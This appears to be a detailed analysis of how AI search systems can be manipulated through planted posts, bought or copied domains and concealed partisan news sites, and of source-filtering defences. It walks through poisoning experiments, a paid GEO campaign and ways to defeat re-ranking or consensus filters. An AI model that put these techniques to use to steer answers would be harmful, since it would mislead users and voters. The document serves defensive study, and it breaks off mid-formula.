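A manipulator can post on somebody else's site instead of building a reputation for their own. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 8 of 10 AI search systems cited an invented concept. Southern reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) that four English-language tools had cited it within seven days, but that most of the experiment's other topics hadn't taken hold.

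The researchers first recorded which domains each system cited in answers to a varied set of questions. Google's AI search and Grok cited Reddit most, while Perplexity cited YouTube most. Between six and ten of each system's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible review. Reddit was one of the harder platforms to post on, because new users need to earn points from other users and moderators delete a lot of content.

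In April 2026 the researchers published articles on three topics across nine platforms that the systems often cited. One topic was the invented concept, one was an opinion on a subject that people already discussed, and one was an invented product. The next table shows how the four English-language tools treated the concept, counting answers from the day each tool first cited a post:

| Tool | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
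|---|---|---|
| Grok | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Google AI | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 10.0% |

The opinion and the product each reached only three of the ten systems. Of the four English-language tools, only Perplexity cited the opinion, and none cited the product.

This fits Southern's summary, but Liu and colleagues also tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and shops, with just three posts on each. Nine showed up in at least one system, and posts on seven were cited by five or more. Invented topics are easy targets because no honest page competes with the planted ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the product was invented too. Questions about which product to buy may also bring up pages about real products, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate the possible causes.

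The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places, and put one of each pair on a platform that AI search often cited and the other on one that it rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first every time. The other platforms needed at least 20 posts to get any result. On a single well-cited platform, citations rose from 24 with one article to 128 with 20, about a fivefold increase for 20 times as many articles. This comparison is rough because each number of articles was tested on a different topic.

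Frequent citation isn't always a sign of reputation. Wenxin, the AI search system of the Chinese company Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to domains that Baidu owns or is closely tied to. That is almost 14 times the share those domains received from other systems. An operator that treated citation counts as a measure of quality could end up rewarding its own affiliates.

### Outside writers on respected sites

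Some news sites, such as the Chinese news portal Sohu, publish outsiders' posts under the same name as their own reporting. Sohu asks new contributors for proof of identity, but allows five posts a day and reviews them within minutes.

Liu and colleagues paid a GEO company $14 to promote an imaging technique they made up. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five sites, including five on Sohu. An hour later Doubao, an AI search system owned by ByteDance, cited one of the Sohu articles and repeated details from it. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

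The company used accounts that already had histories of posts about other businesses, so a rule that distrusted new accounts wouldn't have stopped it. Identity checks didn't help either, because a company can register real people and then sell access to their accounts.

English-language publishers have a similar problem with freelancers and contributors, such as the unverifiable finance writers in Forbes and Entrepreneur. A filter needs to account for who chose and edited a page as well as where it appeared. If a site labels contributors' posts or keeps them in a separate section, software can score them separately. Otherwise, the whole site's score should probably fall, which would give publishers a reason to add the labels.

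### Bought names and copied names

When a newspaper closes and stops paying for its domain, anyone can register the name. Links to it from other newspapers still work, and so do any references to it in an encyclopaedia. PageRank and TrustRank would pass the standing these links confer to the new owner on the first day.

Buying a site that is still running has the same effect and is harder to detect. A lapsed domain normally gets a new registration date when someone else registers it, but a domain sold privately keeps its old date. When Clickout Media took over VideoGamer, its invented writers inherited the site's name and 20-year history. Of the signals in this section, only a check of current outside reporting about the site would have revealed the change.

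Real publishers still own their domains, so clones of known outlets, like Doppelganger's, need new addresses. A copy of a famous newspaper can look authoritative even though its domain is new and has no traffic or links from trusted sites. Reputation signals should therefore work best against this kind of fake.

Reputation checks would fail if the software identified publishers by the name or logo on the page. It has to check the page's address against a list of addresses the publisher really uses. Even this doesn't cover every case, because a manipulator can use a publisher's name without building a site, as with the fake Le Point video.

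### Giving reputation a date

These cases all arise because software usually attaches reputation to a domain name rather than to the people who earned it, and other people can buy the domain or post on it. A better rating would cover one publisher's work in one section of a site during a specific period.

For links, this means counting only those that other sites made after the current owner took over. If 960 of a site's 1,000 links from trusted sites are older than the sale, only 40 count. Articles from before the sale could keep their old standing, but only if their text matches a copy saved at the time, since the new owner can edit the archive.

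Owners don't always announce a sale, so the operator would have to look for signs of one. A new registration date, a new host, a sudden jump in output or a change of subject could each prompt a review. For accounts on open platforms, Liu and colleagues suggest looking for abrupt changes of topic, near-identical posts on several sites and posts that appear at almost the same time. They haven't tested how many honest accounts such checks would flag, and a newspaper that changes its publishing software might set off several of them.

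When a site's rating changes, the operator also has to apply the new rating to its stored copies of the site's pages. The researchers deleted all their articles on the three original topics after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept four days later. An AI search tool could likewise keep using a site that has just lost its good reputation.

Resetting a site's reputation after every sale would be unfair to a newspaper that keeps the same editor and reporters under a new owner. A quick review by a person could restore its standing, and NewsGuard already reviews sites that change hands. Small newspapers that nobody rates would have to wait longer, although their new links would count straight away.

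## Political alignment and hidden ownership

Some sites hide their owner from the day they launch. Partisan local-news lookalikes, also called pink slime, present themselves as independent local newspapers while serving a political campaign or network. Filtering out partisan sites would mostly remove the wrong ones, because a site's political leaning, its reliability and its openness about who runs it are separate, and a lookalike's main fault is that it hides who runs it.

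### Leaning, reliability and concealment

An openly partisan outlet can be accurate, because political leaning mainly affects which facts it reports and what it concludes from them. A left-wing magazine and a right-wing one can both give the correct cost of a tax cut and then disagree about whether it was worth it. Ad Fontes Media's *New Flagship Media Bias Chart Features 134 Web, Podcast and TV/Video Sources* (2026) plots bias and reliability on separate axes. NewsGuard does not count political leaning in its scores. According to InfluenceWatch, NewsGuard gives a high score to the website of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that accuses NewsGuard of favouring the left.

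A site's political leaning can still mislead readers through what the site leaves out. The Kalamazoo Beacon calls itself a site "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities". Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) relays NPR's finding that all 16 of the Beacon's stories were about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives. Even if every sentence in those stories were true, a reader would learn nothing about his opponents.

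The Beacon looked neutral with only a place name, a tagline and a label in the page's code marking each item as a news article. Older networks do slightly more work. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News* describes how a site in the conservative Metric Media network might run neutral updates on voter registration deadlines beside opinion pieces warning of voter fraud. Software that judged political tone one page at a time would classify most of such a site's pages as harmless.

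A reliability score doesn't necessarily reveal concealment either. Under NewsGuard's weights, a site that hides its owner, editors and authors loses 17.5 points. If it also fails to disclose the point of view it advances, it loses another 12.5 and scores 70, still above the cut-off of 60. It would fall below 60 only if the analyst also failed it on a heavier criterion, such as responsible reporting.

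### Lookalikes in election answers

In September 2026, Politico published an audit of seven chatbots by NewsGuard's analysts. The analysts used election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning lookalike news sites, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan lookalike, and only one told the reader that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a lookalike was the only source named in the text, though other links sometimes followed.

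| Chatbot | Answers that cited a lookalike |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages all fit 24 answers per chatbot, so each answer accounts for about four percentage points. ChatGPT's lead over Grok (17 answers against 7) is probably real, but Claude was only one answer behind Copilot and Perplexity.

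Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which would give the search engines more of their pages to find. The two percentages add to exactly 48.2%, so it seems no answer cited lookalikes from both sides.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its own chatbot, which relies on its ratings, will also share revenue with the publishers it cites, according to the Pew Research Center. Choosing the prompts and deciding which sites are lookalikes leaves more room for bias than counting citations does. The prompts also involved particular lookalikes, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate of how often voters see a lookalike site.

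NPR, which doesn't sell site ratings, got a similar figure for ChatGPT using a different set of sites. Its reporters wrote 37 questions and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search each one on 22 and 23 October. According to Bot Mutiny, 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited a network of sites that mostly promote Democrats. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and cited the Beacon.

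The Beacon is one of ten sites in the network that pose as local news, each promoting a different Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each candidate publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The security firm VisionHeight identified 37 sites in total, some covering state and local offices. Most are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records, but they hide who runs them, and NPR couldn't find out. One candidate told NPR she didn't know who was behind the sites, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement.

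NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots' answers to the same question can vary. After OpenAI responded to the findings, NPR repeated one query five times in ChatGPT, which cited the Beacon every time. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its search tools cite a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements". It is hard for people to judge a source when neither the source nor the chatbot's answer names its operator.

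Google's products did better. Gemini cited none of the network's pages, though it declined to answer seven of the questions, and the network didn't appear in AI Overviews or on the first page of Google's search results. In early October, though, VisionHeight had seen at least one of the sites on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia, an established encyclopaedia of American elections. Google said it had detected a violation of its policies and acted on it. This supports removing such sites at the search stage, but the network had been online for weeks by then. It went up on 15 September, seven weeks before the election, and NewsGuard usually goes much longer than that between reviews.

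### Networks on the right

The network NPR described promotes mostly Democrats, and left-leaning sites were cited more in NewsGuard's audit, but Republicans' allies had built lookalike news sites on a large scale years earlier. According to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up 'Fake News' Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*, before the 2020 election Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 sites that supported conservative candidates and repeated Donald Trump's claims about rigged elections. By June 2024, NewsGuard had counted at least 1,265 lookalikes of all leanings. *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reports that they outnumbered American newspapers' websites.

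Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of pink slime local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* names four companies connected to Metric Media (Locality Labs, Franklin Archer, the Record Inc. and Local Government Information Services) and links all five to one man, Brian Timpone. Political candidates and lobbying campaigns have funded some of the network's sites, which disclose little about this funding. The network also sells campaign services, which according to the magazine's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million* include Facebook advertising, public records requests, robocalls, text messages and printed newspapers. A printed newspaper makes a lookalike more convincing, but it costs far more than a website.

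In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, each side had a lookalike news site. American Independent Media, a progressive non-profit, was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news site with no connection to either, named both organisations on 7 August, seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. A chatbot that looked up the publishers, as fact-checkers do, could have found out who was behind the sites.

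The Ballot Brief may have been the most-cited partisan source of the election, and its owner is known. Ben Torres Ezrick built the election reference site with AI to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. Knowing who owns a site lets a reader or a chatbot allow for the owner's views, but it doesn't stop one person from supplying much of what a chatbot tells voters.

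### Finding out who runs a site

An operator could check a site's statement about its ownership against four kinds of outside record. All of them have helped to expose lookalikes, and a manipulator can get around each of them at some cost:

| Record | What it has revealed | What it often leaves out | Cost of hiding from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | The lawyers behind a new publisher | Owners and donors | A small fee for a separate company |
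| Political-spending filings | Payments to lookalike networks | Donors to non-profits, and recent spending | Legal advice, and a non-profit to route the money |
| Domain registration | When each site began | The registrant's name | Usually nothing for the name, and an earlier start for the dates |
| Shared infrastructure | Which sites belong together | Who controls them | Separate accounts and hosting for each site |

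Searching the company register is cheap and sometimes quick. The New York Sun reports that NewsGuard's analysts connected a group of new sites in swing states to American Independent Media. Its founders had incorporated it in Washington five days before the sites went online, and the record listed the law firm of a prominent Democratic elections lawyer. The register showed who had filed the paperwork but not who had provided the money. TheBlaze's *Democratic operatives create more than 50 partisan websites disguised as 'local news'* cites Axios's finding that a company registered in Florida as Local Report Inc. had launched 51 sites. Its name doesn't refer to politics, so a filter that checked only whether a site named a registered company would have passed the sites.

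Spending records come closest to showing who paid for a site, but they tend to arrive late. American non-profits' tax returns often become public a year or more after the spending, so the records for an election site may appear long after the vote. Many of these non-profits also don't have to name their donors publicly.

Technical records are available immediately. VisionHeight and a second investigator, Andreas Sjöstedt of the forensics firm Erebus, used registration and certificate data to study the network that NPR tested. Someone had registered 36 of its 37 sites within eight minutes. The operator could have hidden this pattern by registering the sites at different times, which would have taken more patience than money. Keeping the sites separate in every other respect is more work, because each one needs its own accounts and hosting.

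The records linked the 37 sites to each other but not to a person. A journalist would still need to identify the owner, but the links may be enough for a search filter. The filter's operator can count the network as one source and treat its owner as undisclosed.

Shared records don't prove deception, since honest newspaper chains have them too. The test is whether the sites acknowledge the connection, as chains normally do by naming their parent company on every title. Some honest publishers, such as exiled journalists whose government might punish their relatives, also have good reasons to hide their identity. An operator could let them disclose it privately to a trusted body, such as a press freedom group, which would vouch for them without publishing it. This works only if the body is harder to deceive than a company register.

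### The dispute over raters

Rating a site's reliability takes more political judgement than finding out whether it hides its owner, which takes mostly research. Conservatives have long accused raters of marking down right-leaning outlets. The Media Research Center averaged the NewsGuard scores of outlets that AllSides had classified by political leaning. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports an average of 91 for left-leaning outlets and 66 for right-leaning ones, including Fox News, the Daily Wire and the New York Post.

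The gap is real, and it is wider across NewsGuard's whole database, where Lühring and colleagues found an average score of 26.4 for sites that NewsGuard labels as right-leaning and 60.6 for those it labels as left-leaning. The cause is disputed. The researchers first checked whether NewsGuard's choice of sites to rate was biased. They searched by hand for missing news sites in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Complexity Science Hub says they found almost none with substantial traffic. The missing sites didn't lean systematically to either side.

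They also think it unlikely that NewsGuard marks conservative sites down unfairly. In their view, the United States has many right-wing sites, often small and strongly partisan, that lack professional editorial practices and disclose little about themselves. These sites score badly because NewsGuard's criteria reward such practices and disclosure. Left-leaning sites also scored nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones in Germany and Austria, so the pattern isn't limited to American politics.

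This is better evidence about which sites NewsGuard covers than about how well it scores them. The researchers checked its coverage but didn't re-rate a sample of sites to see whether they would reach the same scores. In a conference presentation, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), they concede that they can't reproduce or validate NewsGuard's ratings. Only about a third of the sites have a label for political leaning, and most of those are American.

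Critics reply that NewsGuard applies its standards unevenly. The Washington Examiner cites USA Today, which scored high although one of its reporters had fabricated sources. One scandal proves little, because NewsGuard's rules allow for serious errors if a site generally corrects them. The Media Research Center's comparison is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation, because small sites without editors can't account for a 25-point gap among outlets as large as Fox News and the New York Post. But the center didn't examine whether those outlets follow the same practices as their left-leaning counterparts, so its comparison can't separate bias from a real difference in practices. Other raters also gave Fox News middling scores.

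A fairer test would have politically mixed raters apply NewsGuard's nine criteria to the same articles with the outlets' names removed. Without the names, raters couldn't be influenced by their existing opinions of the outlets, which many Americans hold strongly. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found an 85-point partisan gap in net trust for both CNN, which Democrats trusted more, and Fox News, which Republicans trusted more. The Daily Caller was the only outlet in the survey that both groups were more likely to distrust than trust. Mixed panels may still work, since *Friends as Sensors* cites evidence that even lay crowds' ratings of sources track those of professional fact-checkers.

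NewsGuard has critics on the left too. In a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), NewsGuard (2026) mentions a dismissed defamation suit by the left-wing site Consortium News. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a rater is neutral, because one side may have a better case.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025 the FTC demanded that NewsGuard hand over records about its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. That September, the agency approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on conditions that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes a Supreme Court opinion in which the Court wrote that it isn't the government's role to decide "what counts as the right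 balance of private expression".

The FTC, by contrast, argues that it is investigating collusion in digital advertising, that NewsGuard can't show retaliation, and that the company has misrepresented remarks by the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026). In April, the FTC and a coalition of states announced action against the largest American advertising agencies over such collusion (FTC, 2026).

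NewsGuard has so far failed to stop the investigation. The trial court refused an injunction, and MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked the appeals court in June to reverse that decision. The appeals court had heard the case by early October. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the merger conditions had caused.

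An AI search operator that licenses ratings could be drawn into the same dispute. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that it would let the agency punish AI companies for answers it considers too "woke". Masnick is a fierce opponent of the FTC's leadership. The draft doesn't ban source ratings, but a company that expects trouble may prefer criteria it can defend without mentioning left or right.

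### Excluding sites by leaning

The simplest way to use alignment is to exclude sites that lean strongly to either side. This has some appeal for election questions, where official candidate lists and non-partisan voter guides can supply most of the facts. It would also have excluded the openly partisan lookalikes in NPR's network.

But the rule needs reliable labels, and political leaning is hard to label. AllSides aims for what *Google News Bias 2026* (Ashcraft, 2026) calls the average judgement of all Americans. When 543 people rated the Wall Street Journal's opinion section without knowing the source, their average rating was "Lean Left". AllSides kept its rating at "Lean Right" and called the case tricky. An operator would have to decide thousands of such cases, across countries where left and right mean different things.

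Worse, excluding sites by political leaning rewards concealment. The filter would remove a partisan magazine that states its views but keep a lookalike local news site that says it covers "issues shaping lakeshore communities". A campaign that publishes under its own name would then have a reason to stop doing so.

### Balancing leanings within an answer

An operator could instead require answers to draw on both sides. For questions of value, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, a reader is probably better off seeing the best arguments from each. Drawing on both sides would also help answer complaints of bias. AllSides (2026) reports that its own audit of news aggregators found that Google News, Apple News, Bing News and Yahoo News overwhelmingly favoured left-leaning outlets, most of all in sections that weren't personalised.

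An uneven political mix of sources can still be fair, because one side may have published more good reporting on a subject. On questions of fact, a quota for each side can require the system to include a source that is wrong. If every good source gives the same turnout figure for an election, the system may only be able to fill the other side's quota with sites that dispute it.

Quotas also give a manipulator reserved places to aim for. Suppose an AI search system has room for ten pages and finds 20 equally relevant ones, 15 left-leaning and five right-leaning. Three of the right-leaning pages belong to one manipulator. If the system picks at random, it will use an average of 1.5 of the manipulator's pages. If it reserves five places for each side, it has to use all three. Manipulators gain this advantage on whichever side has fewer pages, so a left-wing manipulator could do the same on a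 subject that mostly conservative outlets cover.

A manipulator could also pose as the opposition. A site that claims to be conservative but argues badly, or concedes the other side's main points, could take the place of a real conservative outlet in an AI search answer. The answer would look balanced but still favour the manipulator.

For election questions, balancing the candidates is better than balancing the sources. If a user asks who in Michigan's 4th district cares about affordability, the system could take the official list of candidates and search for each one's record and proposals. A manipulator can't add candidates to that list by registering more domains, and the Beacon could affect only what the answer said about McCann.

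### Labelling or down-weighting concealed interests

The remaining option is to ignore a site's political leaning and act on concealment. A site that discloses who runs it, who funds it and what its aims are would keep its normal weight, while one that hides this would rank lower or carry a warning in the answer. The rule applies equally to The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, and an operator can defend it by pointing to records. It also gives a campaign some reason to publish under its own name. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it is reasonable for campaigns to optimise their message for chatbots but deceptive to pose as a news outlet. She thought the sites should at least have disclosed that they were linked.

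Ownership labels have practical weaknesses. Investigators may need weeks to establish who runs a site, and the harm may be done by then. A system that matches names loosely could also attach the warning meant for The Alaska Independent to the Juneau Independent, which helped expose it. And a manipulator can technically comply by naming an obscure company or non-profit. "Published by American Independent Media" wouldn't tell most readers that the publisher is a progressive group trying to influence a Senate race, so the label has to state the publisher's interest as well as its name.

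Down-weighting a source without labelling it also keeps readers from learning why it is missing, so they can't object if the operator is wrong. A label alone leaves the lookalike's claims in the answer. For elections, it seems sensible to do both, but to reduce a source's weight strongly only when several records support the same conclusion.

Software could write part of the label before anyone identifies the owner. For the Beacon, it could have counted 16 stories about one candidate and none about his opponents, found no named operator, and detected that 35 other sites were registered in the same eight minutes.

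## Excluding, re-ranking and weighting sources in retrieval

Once an AI search operator has rated its sources, it can apply the ratings in several ways before the model writes its final answer. It can search only the sites on an allowlist (a list of approved sites), remove the sites on a blocklist, rank pages from unreliable sources lower, or give reliable sources more weight when it combines the answers that different pages support.

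| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Approved sites | Pages from those sites only | Good sites that nobody has approved disappear, and manipulators can still publish on approved ones |
| Blocklist | Rejected sites | Pages from all other sites | New and unrated sites get through |
| Re-ranking | Each page's relevance and its source's reliability weight | The same pages in a new order | A false rating lifts a planted page, and similar ratings leave the order almost unchanged |
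| Weighted combination | Answers from separate pages, with weights | One answer, or a set of pages that agree | Many planted pages, or a few with high weights, outweigh the honest ones |

### What AI search cites without a filter

How much a filter can improve answers depends on what AI search already cites. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded 3,996 web pages that 12 systems cited or returned for 100 questions. The systems were eight language models with web search, Google's ordinary search and three search tools built for AI. Each page got a grade from 1 to 5 on eight metrics:

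| Metric | What earns the top grade |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The page fully answers the question |
| Accuracy | Readers can verify the claims, preferably from primary sources |
| Neutrality | The page has a neutral tone and doesn't push one agenda |
| Freshness | The page is up to date, or fits the period in the question |
| Ownership | The site discloses its owner and funding |
| Author | A named author has credentials that readers can check |
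| Domain authority | The site has a long-established reputation |
| Layout | Advertisements don't get in the way of reading |

The first three metrics count one and a half times as much as the others, and a perfect page scores 100. GPT-5 came first with 89.1. The other 11 systems, including Google's ordinary search at 79.9, scored between 78.3 and 83.4. GPT-5's pages scored especially high on ownership and domain authority, though they were slightly less relevant than Google's.

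These scores don't measure resistance to manipulation. Jin and colleagues planted no false pages, and a fake newspaper could earn high grades for layout, ownership and authorship with invented details. A language model did the grading, and its grades differed from those of two graduate students by about half a point on most metrics and by 0.91 on freshness. The researchers had used the same 45 pages to tune the model, so the model's errors on new pages may be larger. One of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

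A filter might have little to remove for ordinary news questions. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified 96.2% of the news sources cited by OpenAI's models as high quality, compared with 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, chatbots checked claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and nearly 99% of the sources they cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings. A filter should matter more on obscure subjects, where a planted page has less competition.

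A filter also can't stop a model from misreporting a good source. In Seo and colleagues' data, 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to an unsuitable type of source, but 42.3% seriously misrepresented what the source said. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

### Allowlists

NewsGuard (2026) launched its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, in June with an allowlist of about 12,000 sources, chosen from more than 36,000 that its journalists had rated. The approved sources include newspapers, opinion sites, single-author newsletters, local governments, hospitals and universities. The chatbot also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 examples of false claims, which gives some protection if an approved site repeats a falsehood already in the catalogue.

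An allowlist excludes a fake newspaper registered yesterday, so the easiest way in is through a site already on the list. A list that included Wired and Business Insider would have let in Margaux Blanchard's articles, and one that included VideoGamer before its sale would have kept it until somebody noticed the new owner.

Approved sites may also keep their best reporting behind a paywall. Stelter reports in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* that only two sources asked to opt out of NewsGuard AI, but the chatbot uses only text that publishers have made public.

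NewsGuard's launch announcement reports that leading chatbots spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, but gives no matching figure for NewsGuard's own chatbot. The 35% figure may also exaggerate how much an allowlist helps. When NPR tested chatbots on recent state propaganda, using questions that two NewsGuard researchers helped write, the chatbots debunked most of it without an allowlist.

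*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coverage a service can lose when it retrieves only from a restricted collection. The study tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, at a time when Iceland was about to hold a referendum on whether to resume talks on joining. The researchers generated 287 questions and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once from about 670 articles that experts wrote for the service and once from the open web. Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

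| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, if the answer addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

Reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the second row isn't a fair comparison. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

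The first row probably overstates how many questions a news allowlist would leave unanswered. The curated articles came from one site and dated from 2011 to 2013, so they couldn't cover recent events, and an allowlist of thousands of current news sites would cover many more questions. Failing to answer was also fairly harmless here, because in 87% of the reviews that found an answer from the curated articles didn't address the question, the answer stated that the articles lacked the necessary information.

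An operator has to enforce an allowlist in software, not just in the model's instructions. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted sites in the instructions, those sites' share of citations rose only from 12% to 21%.

One compromise is to search approved sites first and use the open web only when they have no answer. In the Icelandic study, this would have sent about half the questions to the open web. If flagged pages were as common on those questions as on the rest, about 18% of all answers would have cited one, instead of 35%. But a manipulator can choose subjects that approved sites don't cover, and the system would then use the open web.

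### Blocklists

A blocklist admits every site that nobody has rejected, so it preserves coverage. It works best against sites that have a documented history of fabrication and can't easily switch domains. Most manipulators can switch domains, and other sites may carry the same claims. This may be why blocking propaganda sites made little difference to Claude's answers in the Global Disinformation Index's small test.

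Blocklists and allowlists can both fail when a search returns a copy of an article. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. A blocklist misses a false story if the copy is on an unlisted site. An allowlist can discard an accurate news agency report because the search returned a copy from an unapproved site.

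Blocking whole domains can also remove too much. Vísir, a large Icelandic news portal, publishes opinion pieces by members of the public in a separate section. Reviewers in the Icelandic study flagged several Vísir pages as untrustworthy, all of them contributed opinion pieces. Blocking only the opinion section would have excluded those pages without losing the newsroom's reporting.

### Re-ranking by reliability

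Re-ranking keeps every page but changes which ones the model is likely to read. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple rule:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × *λ*(*s*).

Here sim(*q*, *d*) measures how similar document *d* is to the question *q*, and *λ*(*s*) is the reliability weight for the document's type of source. The researchers chose the weights by hand:

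| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User's post | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose a user's post has a similarity of 0.90 to the query and a government page has 0.70. The post would rank first on similarity alone. If user posts are weighted 0.4 and government pages 0.9, the post scores 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the government page scores 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the government page ranks first.

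The researchers tested the rule on ten medical questions and a collection of 120 health documents, including ten false ones they had written to resemble the questions closely. For each question, the system found the 15 most similar documents and kept the five with the highest weighted scores. Precision at five, the share of those five that were relevant, rose from 0.48 without the weights to 0.72 with them. But a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the increase doesn't show that the documents were more accurate.

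The false documents' share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14 across all ten questions. It fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. This is surprising, because a false document could score at most 0.40, and a peer-reviewed paper would beat that with a similarity of 0.43. Probably too few of the 15 candidates came from well-rated sources. Re-ranking can't promote a good page that the search didn't find, and it doesn't change the order if every candidate has the same weight.

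Even this modest result depended on metadata that correctly labelled each false document as AI-generated or user-generated. If the user's post in the example above had a false government label, it would score 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81 and return to first place. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that a manipulator could bypass the penalty this way. On the web, the operator would have to work out the labels itself, and much of the evidence for them comes from the site's owner.

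The gap between the highest and lowest weights matters too. On four of the questions, precision was 0.50 without weights, 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and 0.80 with a gap of 0.65. Published ratings aren't always numeric. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), 51% of the MBFC ratings were only category labels, so an operator would have to decide how many points each label was worth.

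Source weights also depend on who sets them. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), people without journalism expertise judged about 95% of mainstream news outlets trustworthy, while experts judged 30% of them not credible. Weights based on popular opinion would therefore favour these outlets more than experts think they deserve.

### Choosing pages that agree

Re-ranking ignores whether pages contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG, the system by Shen and colleagues that keeps the largest group of consistent pages, uses a graph to find that group:

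1. Once a language model has answered the question from each page separately, the system drops pages with no relevant information.
2. A second model compares each pair of remaining answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the system links the two pages in the graph.
3. The system keeps the largest group of pages with no links between them, using search rank to break ties.
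4. The language model writes the final answer using only that group.

Suppose a user asks whether a car seat is under a safety recall. Three honest pages report that it is, and two pages by the manufacturer deny it. The system keeps the three honest pages because they are the larger group. If the manufacturer adds a third page, the groups are equal and the system keeps the one that includes the top-ranked page. If the manufacturer adds a fourth, the system keeps the manufacturer's pages regardless of ranking.

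Shen and colleagues prove that the system keeps exactly the honest pages if the second model never makes a mistake and most of the pages are honest. The proof assumes that honest pages never contradict each other and always contradict planted ones.

If the second model does make mistakes, their proof allows at most a fifth of the pages to be planted. Let *m* be the number of honest pages. The chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest pages must be below

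*μ*/*m*,

and the chance of missing one between an honest page and a planted page must be below

((1 − *μ*)*m* − 1)/((1 + *δ*)*em*),

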